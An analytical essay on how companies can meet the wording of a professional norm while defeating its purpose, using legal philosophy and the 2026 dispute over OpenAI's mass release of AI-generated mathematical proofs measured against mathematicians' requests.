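# When AI developers meet the wording of a professional norm and defeat its purpose

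## What does it mean to obey a norm and defeat its purpose?

Professional bodies and civil-society groups often ask AI companies to follow certain practices, such as publishing particular documents or running particular checks. Outsiders can usually see whether a company has done so, but often find it much harder to see whether it has addressed the concern behind the request. A company can do what the groups asked, and the problem they were worried about can still happen.

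During 2026, AI systems became able to solve major open problems in mathematics, sometimes with proofs that no human had understood. In September, a group called AGMAI responded with *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations it drew up after asking mathematicians for their views and receiving over 600 replies. When nobody yet understands a proof, AGMAI wants the company to name the model, publish the prompts, put the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and, as far as possible, formalise the proof. To formalise a proof is to rewrite it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A company could do all of this and still release a proof that is certainly correct but that no human can follow, even though AGMAI had called human understanding "of paramount importance". AGMAI recognised this problem and also asked companies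 to pay for the work of understanding, so the example is simpler than what happened when OpenAI released its results in October 2026.

A *norm* is a rule or request, legally binding or not, by which a profession or group says how work should be done. Its *letter* is what its words explicitly require. Its *purpose* is the outcome its writers wanted to secure or prevent. A *proxy* is something easier to observe that a norm requires or measures in place of its purpose.

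Mathematicians have used the last of these words themselves. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, which describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solved problem used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something new, because somebody had to understand it in order to solve it. An AI system can now supply the solution without the understanding. (Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once people aim at the measure, is a more general version of this worry.)

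### Why rules and purposes come apart

Legal philosophers have long argued about the letter and purpose of rules, often using the example of a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the words do not dictate.

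Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a rule against vehicles in the park was probably not meant to exclude war memorials. Fuller argued that an ordinary car seems an easy case only because we already know roughly what the rule is for. Whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or its footpaths safe, a noisy car has to stay outside.

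Another of Fuller's examples fits the present subject better. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and its target is evidently people who use the station as a bedroom. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other settled down for the night with a blanket and a pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. The rule is over-inclusive because its wording covers the passenger, whom nobody wanted to punish, and under-inclusive because it misses the man with the pillow.

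The man with the pillow would presumably have broken the rule within the hour. If he had instead lain awake on the bench until morning, he would have obeyed every word of the statute, but the weary passengers would still have spent the night standing.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, also prefers Fuller's example of the passenger asleep in the station to his example of the truck in the park. One can dispute whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, and if it isn't, the rule's words don't conflict with its purpose. The passenger was clearly asleep, because sleep is a physiological state. Schauer also finds a problem with Fuller's wider claim that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without consulting its purpose. The truck is a hard case for the rule only because it is a vehicle, whatever the rule is for. Fuller could not have used a bed of poppies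 as his example, because it isn't a vehicle.

Someone can obey a norm's words and defeat its purpose only if, as Hart held, the words have some meaning apart from that purpose. Otherwise, defeating the purpose would simply be disobedience. Hart later conceded that a legal system may fix the core of a rule by purpose or intent instead of plain language, but not that it must. Schauer thinks a system sometimes has good reason to keep to the plain language. It may be worth accepting an occasional bad result to deny judges and police officers the power to rewrite a rule whenever they think they know better.

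*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives a general reason to doubt that drafters can avoid this problem by writing a rule that fits its purpose. A rule covers a class of cases defined by some feature that only usually goes with what matters. Legislators want responsible drivers, so they set a minimum age of sixteen, knowing that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and that some adults drive badly. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits bears and pigs. More careful drafting can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, since even a rule that fits every case its drafters imagined may misfire in one they could not have imagined.

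An official also cannot avoid the gap between a rule's letter and its purpose by setting the rule aside whenever it misfires, because that reduces it to a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, a rule in the full sense exists only where people treat the generalisation as a reason to act even when following it leads to the wrong result. The gap is therefore part of having a rule, and DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the subject, reports that Schauer does not regard rules with such gaps as defective.

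The same reasoning applies to mathematics. If mathematicians judged a proof only by whether its author had formalised it, they would accept proofs that nobody can follow and reject a clear paper whose author had never learned Lean. Fuller's two men came before a judge, who could ask what the statute was for. But a voluntary request to an AI company usually has no judge, and the first person to decide what it means works for the company.

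### Creative compliance

Some people deliberately exploit the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes four responses to a tax bill. People may pay willingly, pay and complain, hide the money, or, if they can afford it, have lawyers change the form of their affairs until the tax no longer applies. McBarnet calls the last response *creative compliance*, which means complying with the letter of the law "while totally undermining the policy behind the words".

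One of her examples concerns national insurance, a British levy on wages, which both employers and employees pay. Financial firms began to pay part of their staff's salaries as bonuses in shares, which were exempt from the levy. The government extended the levy to any payment in a "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms then switched to fine wine, which staff could turn into cash immediately but which was not traded on any recognised exchange.

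British company law provides another example of a scheme made to fit a definition exactly. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. So a parent would take half the shares in a new company and give its bank the other half. Each would appoint half the directors, but the parent's directors would have two votes for every one that the bank's directors had. The parent won every vote, but the new company met neither criterion, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts. Well-known British companies routinely used such schemes in the 1980s.

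McBarnet attributes creative compliance both to how laws are drafted and to an attitude that treats the law as material to work on rather than a policy one ought to help carry out. She adds that its status as compliance is "only a claim" until a court has ruled on it, and that the claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. For her earlier article, *Whiter Than White Collar Crime* (1991), she interviewed 105 accountants, lawyers, judges, tax officials and others. She distinguished evaders, who hide their transactions, from avoiders, who disclose them and argue that the law exempts them. An AI company that publishes what it did and points to the wording of a request is in the avoider's position.

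*Constructing Compliance*, an article on tax law, objects that this way of talking assumes everyone involved shares an understanding of what the rules require. If they honestly disagree, saying that one side kept the letter and evaded the spirit takes the other side's reading for granted. The objection is strong where a norm is vague, but much weaker in the wine example, because nobody could have thought the government wanted firms to pay bonuses in wine.

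### Practices that miss their goal

A norm can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit its wording. Sociologists of organisations use the word *decoupling* for a separation between things that are supposed to go together. For years they mostly studied the gap between policy and practice, where an organisation adopts a policy on paper and carries on as before. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that this focus hid a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, where the organisation does what the policy requires but gets no closer to the goal. When the link between an activity and its goal is opaque, they argue, monitoring and evaluating the activity makes organisations more complicated, keeps them in perpetual reform and often diverts resources from their core goals.

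Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both gaps among 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They asked about strategic plans, which charities had borrowed from business, often because a funder insisted. Ninety-three of the 200 had a plan or were writing their first. Some charities did little with their plan. Others made planning a routine but struggled to connect it with their existing priorities. The article also discusses audits, which organisations do carry out, with committees and officers to manage them, but which may have little to do with the organisation's purpose.

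That article judges a practice by the organisation's own ends. If a firm's recycling scheme recycles well but does little for the firm's main business, the article counts this as decoupling. A norm, however, is meant to serve the ends of the people who wrote it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the concept to ends outside the organisation, urging researchers to move from asking whether companies carry out social-responsibility activities to asking how those activities affect the environment and society. In this sense, which is the one needed here, *means–ends decoupling* occurs when an organisation really carries out a required practice but the practice does not achieve the goal behind it.

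Decoupling, unlike creative compliance, need not be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), a study of 17 multinational corporations with 359 interviews, found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the separation was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. This evidence concerns the gap between policy and practice, which looks more like hypocrisy than the gap between a practice and its goal. If the first can arise without anyone planning it, surely the second can too, even when people follow the practice sincerely.

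### A test for true cases

To say that a company obeyed a norm and defeated its purpose is to make four claims, and any of them may be false.

1. The company did what the words of the norm required.
2. The norm's authors made the goal identifiable in their own text.
3. The goal went unserved.
4. The authors meant this norm to serve that goal.

The second condition is there because a critic who dislikes an outcome can nearly always invent a worthy purpose for the norm afterwards and say the outcome defeats it. AGMAI's recommendations easily meet this condition because they open with a statement of principles about human understanding.

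The third can be hard to establish because some goals take a long time to reach. The declaration that Tao published describes a long process of talks, discussions and simplifications between the solution of a famous problem and its appearance in a textbook. If nobody understands a proof a month after its release, people may only need more time.

The fourth condition matters because a single document can contain requests with different aims. AGMAI's request that papers be placed in independent repositories is meant to give each paper a permanent identifier and a record of later changes. A company that deposits a confusing paper there has not defeated the immediate purpose of that request, even if it has done nothing for the document's wider purpose. The conditions therefore have to be applied to each request separately before anyone draws a conclusion about the whole document.

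Several things resemble a true case but aren't one. In a *plain breach*, the words forbid what somebody did, as when the man with the pillow actually falls asleep. *Selective compliance* means following some parts of a norm and not others. If a company formalises its proofs but keeps its prompts secret and pays nobody to study the results, and understanding then suffers, those two refusals may well be the reason. *Compliance for show* means announcing a policy and not following it, as when the company says it will formalise its proofs and then doesn't. Some norms, however, require only a published policy, and a company that publishes one and ignores it has kept to the letter of such a norm.

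The harm a norm is meant to prevent may also have a cause the norm was not meant to address. If a branch falls on someone walking in Hart's park, the ban on vehicles has not protected the walker, but nobody has defeated the ban's purpose. Likewise, human understanding might decline because universities cut posts in mathematics, but no request about how to release proofs was meant to prevent such cuts.

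The test does not depend on motive, because a company that sincerely wants to help can carry out every request and still fail to serve the goal. Motives are also hard to observe from outside, whereas the text of a request and the record of what a company released are often public. Bad faith does make a case more blameworthy, and creative compliance probably requires something close to it.

Pure cases, which meet all four conditions, are uncommon among requests to AI developers, although McBarnet found creative compliance to be pervasive in business. The difference is probably due to enforcement. A taxpayer who ignores an inconvenient rule faces a penalty, and so has a reason to satisfy every word of it, whereas a company that receives a voluntary request can decline the burdensome part, which is easier than finding a way to satisfy only its wording. Requests also tend to come in bundles,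 with qualifications such as "as far as possible" that make it hard to say whether anyone has met them. Most of the cases that follow, from mathematics and elsewhere, meet some of the four conditions and fail or only arguably meet the others, so each needs its own assessment.

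## What did mathematicians ask of AI companies in 2026?

Mathematicians published three prominent statements about AI between June and September 2026. The first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), took the longest to write. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group of sixteen drafted the declaration over the next eight months. In a post with the same title, Harris (2026), a member of the group, recalled long discussions among people whose relations to AI were "extremely varied". Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes another member, Rodrigo Ochigame, as saying that the process "tested everyone's patience". The group published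 the declaration on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The 25 Fields medallists took about a week to write their declaration, which was published on 11 September. Tao thought it unfortunate that they had no time to consult as the Leiden group had done, but they judged the situation too urgent to wait. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the declaration by 22 September, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

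The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) was formed partly because of an approach from OpenAI. After the medallists' declaration, the company spoke to several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and organised independently. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the group's nine members, told The Harvard Crimson, "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Hairer is the only member who was also among the 25 medallists.

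AGMAI introduced itself on 21 September in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes the group's current task as advising OpenAI on how to release "a large number of significant results". OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, puts the number at more than 100 long-standing open problems. The model that solved them had begun training on 28 August. AGMAI issued its recommendations on 29 September.

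### What the mathematicians wanted to protect

The Leiden group set out five values and then five threats to them. The two lists roughly correspond:

1. A proof gives certainty and also explains why its conclusion is true. AI systems can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones.
2. Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. AI systems frequently return other people's ideas without citing them.
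3. Nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument. AI may change who gets hired and funded, to the disadvantage of people who lack access to the technology or don't want to use it.
4. Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper for anyone to judge.
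5. Mathematicians build up understanding and judgement, and they choose their own questions. Companies may favour questions that suit automation, and the field may permanently lose some of its broader understanding.

The Leiden group's text, which reflects the technology of May 2026, lists unreliable proofs as the first threat. By September the medallists were writing about systems that could solve major outstanding problems, and they worried mainly that correct answers would arrive faster than people could absorb them. They feared that the "mass production" of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

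The medallists wanted to protect the slow work of giving talks about a solution and simplifying it, as well as the training of students, who often receive problems chosen to develop their skills. Both depend on people meeting each other. The medallists wrote that without mathematicians willing to develop an AI system's ideas and connect them to existing mathematics, those ideas "would never become fully alive".

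Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. If outsiders submitted questions and received answers without the reasons, they would often submit the wrong question, because people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know. If Cohn is right, people outside mathematics also have reason to care about understanding, even when the answers are correct.

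### What they asked companies to do

The Leiden Declaration is long but contains very little that a company could obey. The working group addressed eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians, eight to mathematical organisations and funders, and four to policymakers. The part on commercial AI mostly describes problems. It ends by calling on "collaborations between mathematicians and industry" to meet, at minimum, the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and to let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policies.

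That request relies on recommendations elsewhere in the document, so a company has to work out for itself which ones apply. It also has a penumbra in Hart's sense, meaning cases that its wording does not clearly cover. A professor working with an AI company is plainly in a collaboration, but it is less clear whether a company's own staff are in one when they give an open problem to a model and publish the result. The group explained that it asked for so little because mathematicians have recognised standing in academic and public policymaking but "no comparable role" in corporate decisions.

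The medallists asked for even less. Their only explicit request was that companies, mathematicians and society urgently address the issues. One can guess at other requests from their objections to rushed announcements without a proper write-up or citations. But their declaration contains almost no specific requirements, so a company that ignored its purpose could hardly claim to have complied with its wording.

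When a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI calls for the old customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. Its more detailed requests concern papers that nobody yet understands. The first five, in Step I, cover the initial release, and Step II covers funding.

| Request | What AGMAI asks the company to do | Words that leave room |
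|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the literature and cite whoever first had the ideas, even if the model found them independently; have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction | Companies should do "the best they can with their models" |
| 2 | Deposit results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls; refrain from using releases as marketing | "in a timely manner"; "strongly recommend" |
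| 3 | Publish the model's name, the prompts, its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote out while working), the time taken and the estimated cost | The chain of thought may be "summarized"; raw outputs are only "strongly encouraged" |
| 4 | Formalise the proof to community standards | "As far as possible" |
| 5 | Document how AI came to be used on each problem; for a large batch, also report how the company chose the problems and how many comparable ones the models failed to solve | "comparable difficulty" |
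| Step II | Pay for the work of understanding, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide who gets the money | "significant support" |

Some of these qualifications do less damage than others. A proof may rest on standard theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean, so an unqualified demand for formalisation could delay a paper for a long time. AGMAI therefore lets a company leave gaps, but asks it to state clearly which parts it has formalised. Outsiders can check that statement, but they have no similar way to check whether a company has given "significant support". AGMAI says the amount should depend on the importance and complexity of the results, but a company and a mathematician could disagree about the right amount by a factor of a hundred.

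The phrase "the best they can" is also awkward, because only the company knows what its unreleased model can do. If a paper is badly written, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the model was incapable of better or nobody asked it for better.

### What the requests stand in for

Most of these requests are meant to achieve something other than human understanding, so meeting them is weak evidence that understanding will follow.

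Formalisation is the clearest case. Lean can confirm only that a proof proves the statement it was given. Somebody must still check that this statement is the famous conjecture and not a subtly different one, as the Leiden group had pointed out in June. AGMAI therefore asked for a "challenge file", which states the theorem separately so that a program can compare it with what the proof establishes. This is a sensible safeguard for correctness, but it also means that a person need only read the short statement and nobody has to read the argument.

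Companies also have their own reasons to be good at formalisation. The Leiden group explained that a formal proof can be checked without human oversight, so developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results to train their models. Of the things mathematicians might have requested, formalisation is probably the closest to what the companies were already doing. A reader commenting on *A Modest Proposal* (Woit, 2026), a blog post about OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, predicted that the company might treat verification in Lean as a reason to explain nothing else.

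The disclosures in requests 3 and 5 mainly concern how AI does mathematics. Woit had called for similar documentation so that other mathematicians could adopt the methods, settle questions of priority and distinguish a result obtained by typing "solve problem X" from one that needed human insight. One reader objected that nobody demands a reproducible account of how a human had an idea while putting the bins out. Woit answered that mathematicians need to know how these new tools get their results in order to decide how to deal with them, and that reproducibility wasn't the point. The count of failures in request 5 has a similar use, since a company that solved a hundred problems might have tried 120 or 10,000.

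Request 1 comes closer to the goal of understanding, because readers are more likely to understand a clear paper that cites its sources. But AGMAI still asks for a paper written in a certain style, and a model might write a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements for an argument whose central idea no reader understands.

None of the five requests replaces the old requirement that a human take responsibility for the work. Wood listed four ways in which AI output falls short of scholarly norms: it often includes plagiarism, it presents ideas unclearly, it leaves the scientific process undocumented, and "usually there's no human who is willing to take responsibility". Requests 1, 3 and 5 address her first three complaints. AGMAI could hardly ask someone to vouch for an argument that nobody understands, so it relies on formalisation to check that the argument is correct.

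AGMAI's recommendations on unread proofs are hard to reconcile with the Leiden Declaration, which held that responsibility for correctness, and for complete and accurate citations, "remains exclusively with the human authors". A company could follow AGMAI's procedure in every detail and still fall short of that standard. Perhaps this is because the committee was writing in September about a problem that had barely existed in May. Still, mathematicians' requests never formed one consistent list.

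Step II rests on AGMAI's second principle, that a company releasing results without human understanding "must take responsibility for ensuring that human understanding will follow". This is the only place where AGMAI makes the outcome itself the company's duty. The third principle limits how the company may fulfill that duty. The development of understanding has to remain "organic and community led", and AI companies should not direct it.

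Together, these principles make a company responsible for something it isn't allowed to manage. Under them it can contribute little except money, which is presumably why Step II is about funding. According to Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, AGMAI has in mind grants or conferences run by outside nonprofits. Paying for these is a much better proxy for understanding than a Lean file, since mathematicians would spend time on the proofs. It is still a proxy, because they might take the grant and fail to understand the proof.

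### The request to stop

AGMAI makes its most far-reaching request in its opening paragraph, before its numbered principles. The group says that some companies are testing advanced problems on models other scientists cannot use. It does not endorse this, and writes, "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." None of the three principles repeats the request, and the first begins "If AI labs produce significant mathematical results".

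Everything after that opening is a *conditional request*, which applies only if a company has refused, or has already failed, to do something more important. Needle exchanges work the same way. The staff advise their clients to quit heroin, but give clean needles to those who still inject it. Nobody takes the needles as a recommendation of heroin, and a client who uses a clean one has not followed the advice to quit.

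AGMAI had a practical reason to write in this form. OpenAI's model had already solved the problems when the company asked for advice, so a request to stop testing would have come too late, and somebody had to decide what to do with the proofs. AGMAI wanted companies to release such results as soon as possible, without waiting for a mathematician to understand them.

Hairer gave further reasons for advising companies that might ignore the advice. If mathematicians refused to say how to do better when a company asked, they could hardly complain that it had behaved badly. Refusing would also have given OpenAI an easy way to portray them as "out of touch luddites". And the medallists, Hairer among them, had just called on companies to address the problem. Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that giving advice was useful, because the companies could easily have hired academics to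 teach them academic standards if they had cared at all. Buzzi may be right about the companies' motives, but published advice also lets everyone else compare a company's conduct with what mathematicians had requested.

The community's views probably made a flat prohibition harder to write. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality" of survey respondents, not necessarily a majority, supported its recommendations. The survey also covered only OpenAI's announcement of many results without details, whereas the recommendations are meant for any company. At a summit in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry called for sustained partnerships with AI companies, guided by mathematicians (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

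The weakness of a conditional request is that a company can quote only its second half. Suppose a company continues testing problems on a private model, formalises the proofs, puts them in an independent repository and announces that it has followed AGMAI's recommendations on release. The announcement would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that AGMAI approved of the whole project. Even before AGMAI had made any recommendations, OpenAI described the group's role as "to guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". Both happen after testing is over, so this description did not cover advice against testing.

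Hairer had expected companies to "spin" whatever AGMAI told them. The Association for Human Mathematics thought this had happened by 7 October, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of results. AHM (2026) accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's position. This accusation seems too strong for the release itself, because AGMAI had told companies to publish the results they already had. It applies much better to any testing that a company continued after 29 September.

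It is also unclear what a company would have to do to comply with the request to stop. Literally, a "proprietary" model is any model that a company owns, including those the public can pay to use. But AGMAI's first sentence is about models that "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", and Woit accordingly took the demand to concern "unreleased proprietary models". On that reading, a company could comply by letting mathematicians use the model, and could continue its own work on mathematics.

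AGMAI's closing remarks on access support this reading. In the summary by Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the recommendations, AGMAI tells companies that they would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. Alonso adds that AGMAI wants to avoid a hierarchical division in world science. Access would clearly serve fairness, but its effect on understanding is harder to predict. Mathematicians could question a model about an obscure proof until they understood it, or use it to produce thousands more proofs that nobody has read.

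## Did OpenAI do what mathematicians asked, and did the feared outcome follow?

OpenAI met a few of AGMAI's requests, met others for only a small share of its results, and openly declined to stop testing advanced problems on its internal models. AGMAI made its recommendations on 29 September 2026, one week before OpenAI's mass release on 6 October, so haste may explain some of the gaps. But mathematicians had been making several of the same complaints since August.

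### From ten results to several hundred

At the start of August, OpenAI announced ten results that its model Astra had produced during internal testing for about $2,000 in total. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists spent the next few days reading the nearly 250-page paper and found that two of the most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without citing them properly, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

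One of these results concerns how tightly balls can fit into a box in a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as new. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, had published that argument with a collaborator in 2016. He said that OpenAI's behaviour seemed "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. The other result shows that at least one group (a kind of algebraic structure) lacks a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was more lenient. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed "the big PR machine" for an announcement that left out the earlier progress. OpenAI later corrected the announcement.

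Miller was objecting to a paper and Fournier-Facio to a press release. AGMAI's first two requests, on citations and on marketing, cover both complaints.

In September OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company had verified its proof in Lean, but Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that readers feared Lean had checked a weaker claim than OpenAI's text stated. AGMAI's challenge file is meant to expose such a mismatch. On 22 September Hairer complained that companies were releasing major results on their own websites with "abject levels of scholarship". By then OpenAI had acknowledged that the pace of the model's progress had surprised its own mathematicians, and that it had been discussing how to prepare the field.

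The mass release followed on 6 October. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had "drawn on" AGMAI's advice and public recommendations. The most celebrated paper in the batch concerns the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal".

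OpenAI released 722 papers (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*) and later withdrew three, which is why *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total as 719. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, or roughly two papers for each. Pearl's figure of 377 results is slightly higher, probably because of a different counting method.

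Leech and colleagues report that 14 other papers had needed repairs by 10 October. They consider this normal for frontier research, and human work also contains plenty of mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math formalised a famous proof about finite groups, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Still, the three withdrawals and 14 repairs include only problems found within four days.

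### The release measured against the requests

In the table below, the third column shows whether OpenAI met the wording of each request. The fourth shows whether OpenAI served the request's immediate aim, such as correctness or a permanent record, rather than human understanding, which AGMAI did not expect any one request to secure.

| Request | What OpenAI did | Letter met? | Immediate aim served? |
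|---|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, and announced further results on 26 October | No | No |
| 1: Citations and readable papers | Released papers and promised better citations and exposition in future | Doubtful | Partly |
| 2: Independent repository; no marketing | Used its own GitHub repository, with a record of revisions | No on the repository; disputable on marketing | Partly |
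| 3: Model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, plus estimates of computing | For ten results at most | Barely |
| 4: Formalisation | Published complete Lean proofs for about 42% | Arguably | Yes, for those results |
| 5: How AI came to be used; number of failures | Reported about 4,000 attempted problems | Mostly | Yes |
| Step II: Funding for understanding | Pledged $5 million towards a joint effort of $15 million | Arguably | Too early to tell |

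OpenAI openly declined the request to stop. It said that it wanted to put the model in scientists' hands, and that it was therefore "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models" on mathematics and other sciences. It seems to have continued doing so. On 26 October, almost four weeks after AGMAI asked companies to stop, it announced further results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One of the manuscripts, which Pearl links to, is dated 25 October.

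OpenAI's reason has some merit. A company should know what a model can do before releasing it, and problems with known answers would make a poor test because a model this strong would probably solve most of them. But OpenAI could have learnt a good deal from a few dozen open problems, and it gave the model about 4,000. Measuring the model's ability doesn't obviously require that many, and the more problems the company tries, the more proofs it has to ask other people to absorb.

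The request for an independent repository is the simplest to judge. OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share files, and whoever runs an account there can alter or delete its contents. OpenAI in effect conceded that this repository was not independent, since it said it was still looking for "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet the guidelines. It did set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and outsiders could see which ones it had withdrawn. That serves part of the request's aim, although readers depend on OpenAI to keep the record intact.

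It is harder to say whether OpenAI used the release as marketing. Its post on X had 15.2 million views, which doesn't prove that it meant to sell anything. OpenAI boasted less in this announcement than in the one in August, but it mentioned that it was working on releasing the model behind the results, which a reader could reasonably take as an advertisement for a future product.

OpenAI fell furthest short on disclosure. AGMAI had asked for the prompts and a chain of thought "for each result released", but OpenAI provided either for only ten results, fewer than 3% of the total. Leech and colleagues also object that OpenAI presented compressed summaries of the model's attempts as "reasoning traces". Their objection to the label is fair, but AGMAI had explicitly allowed summaries, so only the other 362 results fail its request. Mathematicians can learn something about the model's methods from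 the ten examples, but they can't tell whether a particular proof among the rest began with a one-line question or a substantial hint from an expert.

Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a broader complaint in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*. He wrote the day after the release that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or how it had trained the model, and that its report "would never pass peer review". He was wrong to add that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate, because OpenAI had published statistics on the problems it attempted. His complaint about procedure holds up better. OpenAI referred to a standard procedure for most of the results, but according to Leech and colleagues, it said that the proof about the zeta function had not come from that procedure. The general description is therefore least useful for understanding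 how the model reached its most famous result.

OpenAI gave more information about cost. It said the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to $100 to $1,000 per result.

Most of the results had no complete formal proof in the first week, though the reported figures differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that about a third had formal proofs when OpenAI announced them, whereas Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% on 10 October. OpenAI had promised to add more proofs as it obtained them, which may account for the difference.

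In early October, OpenAI could plausibly claim that it had formalised its proofs "as far as possible", as AGMAI had asked, because formalising the rest would have caused a long delay, which AGMAI had accepted as an excuse. That claim is weaker now. Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by 9 November its researchers said they could do the same work in 30 hours. AGMAI's wording therefore requires more formalisation than it did two months earlier. A fixed figure, such as half of all proofs, would not have had this advantage.

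The request could work well where OpenAI supplied a formal proof. The formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. This leaves little room for the kind of mismatch that troubled readers of the Navier–Stokes proof, and someone outside the company has repeated the check. But for the batch as a whole, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

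Request 5 came closest to full success. OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 results represent a success rate of 9%. That rate includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. That rate may refer to a quite different set of problems, but anyone who remembered only that announcement would have overestimated the model's reliability, and the disclosure corrects this. The disclosure also took OpenAI almost no effort, since the company must have kept a list of the problems it posed.

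One can say less about citations and exposition. OpenAI committed to "further improving" both in future releases, so it evidently thought they could be better. That admission is awkward because the mathematicians had asked companies to do the best they could before release. OpenAI complied only if its model could not yet have written clearer papers, and outsiders had no way to check this.

On 6 October, OpenAI promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes on major AI results. On 15 October, the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, said it would join OpenAI and Anthropic in committing $15 million in funding and resources to mathematicians who evaluate AI-generated research. OpenAI's share is $5 million, according to EconoTimes. If the foundation decides who receives the money, the arrangement is close to what AGMAI described.

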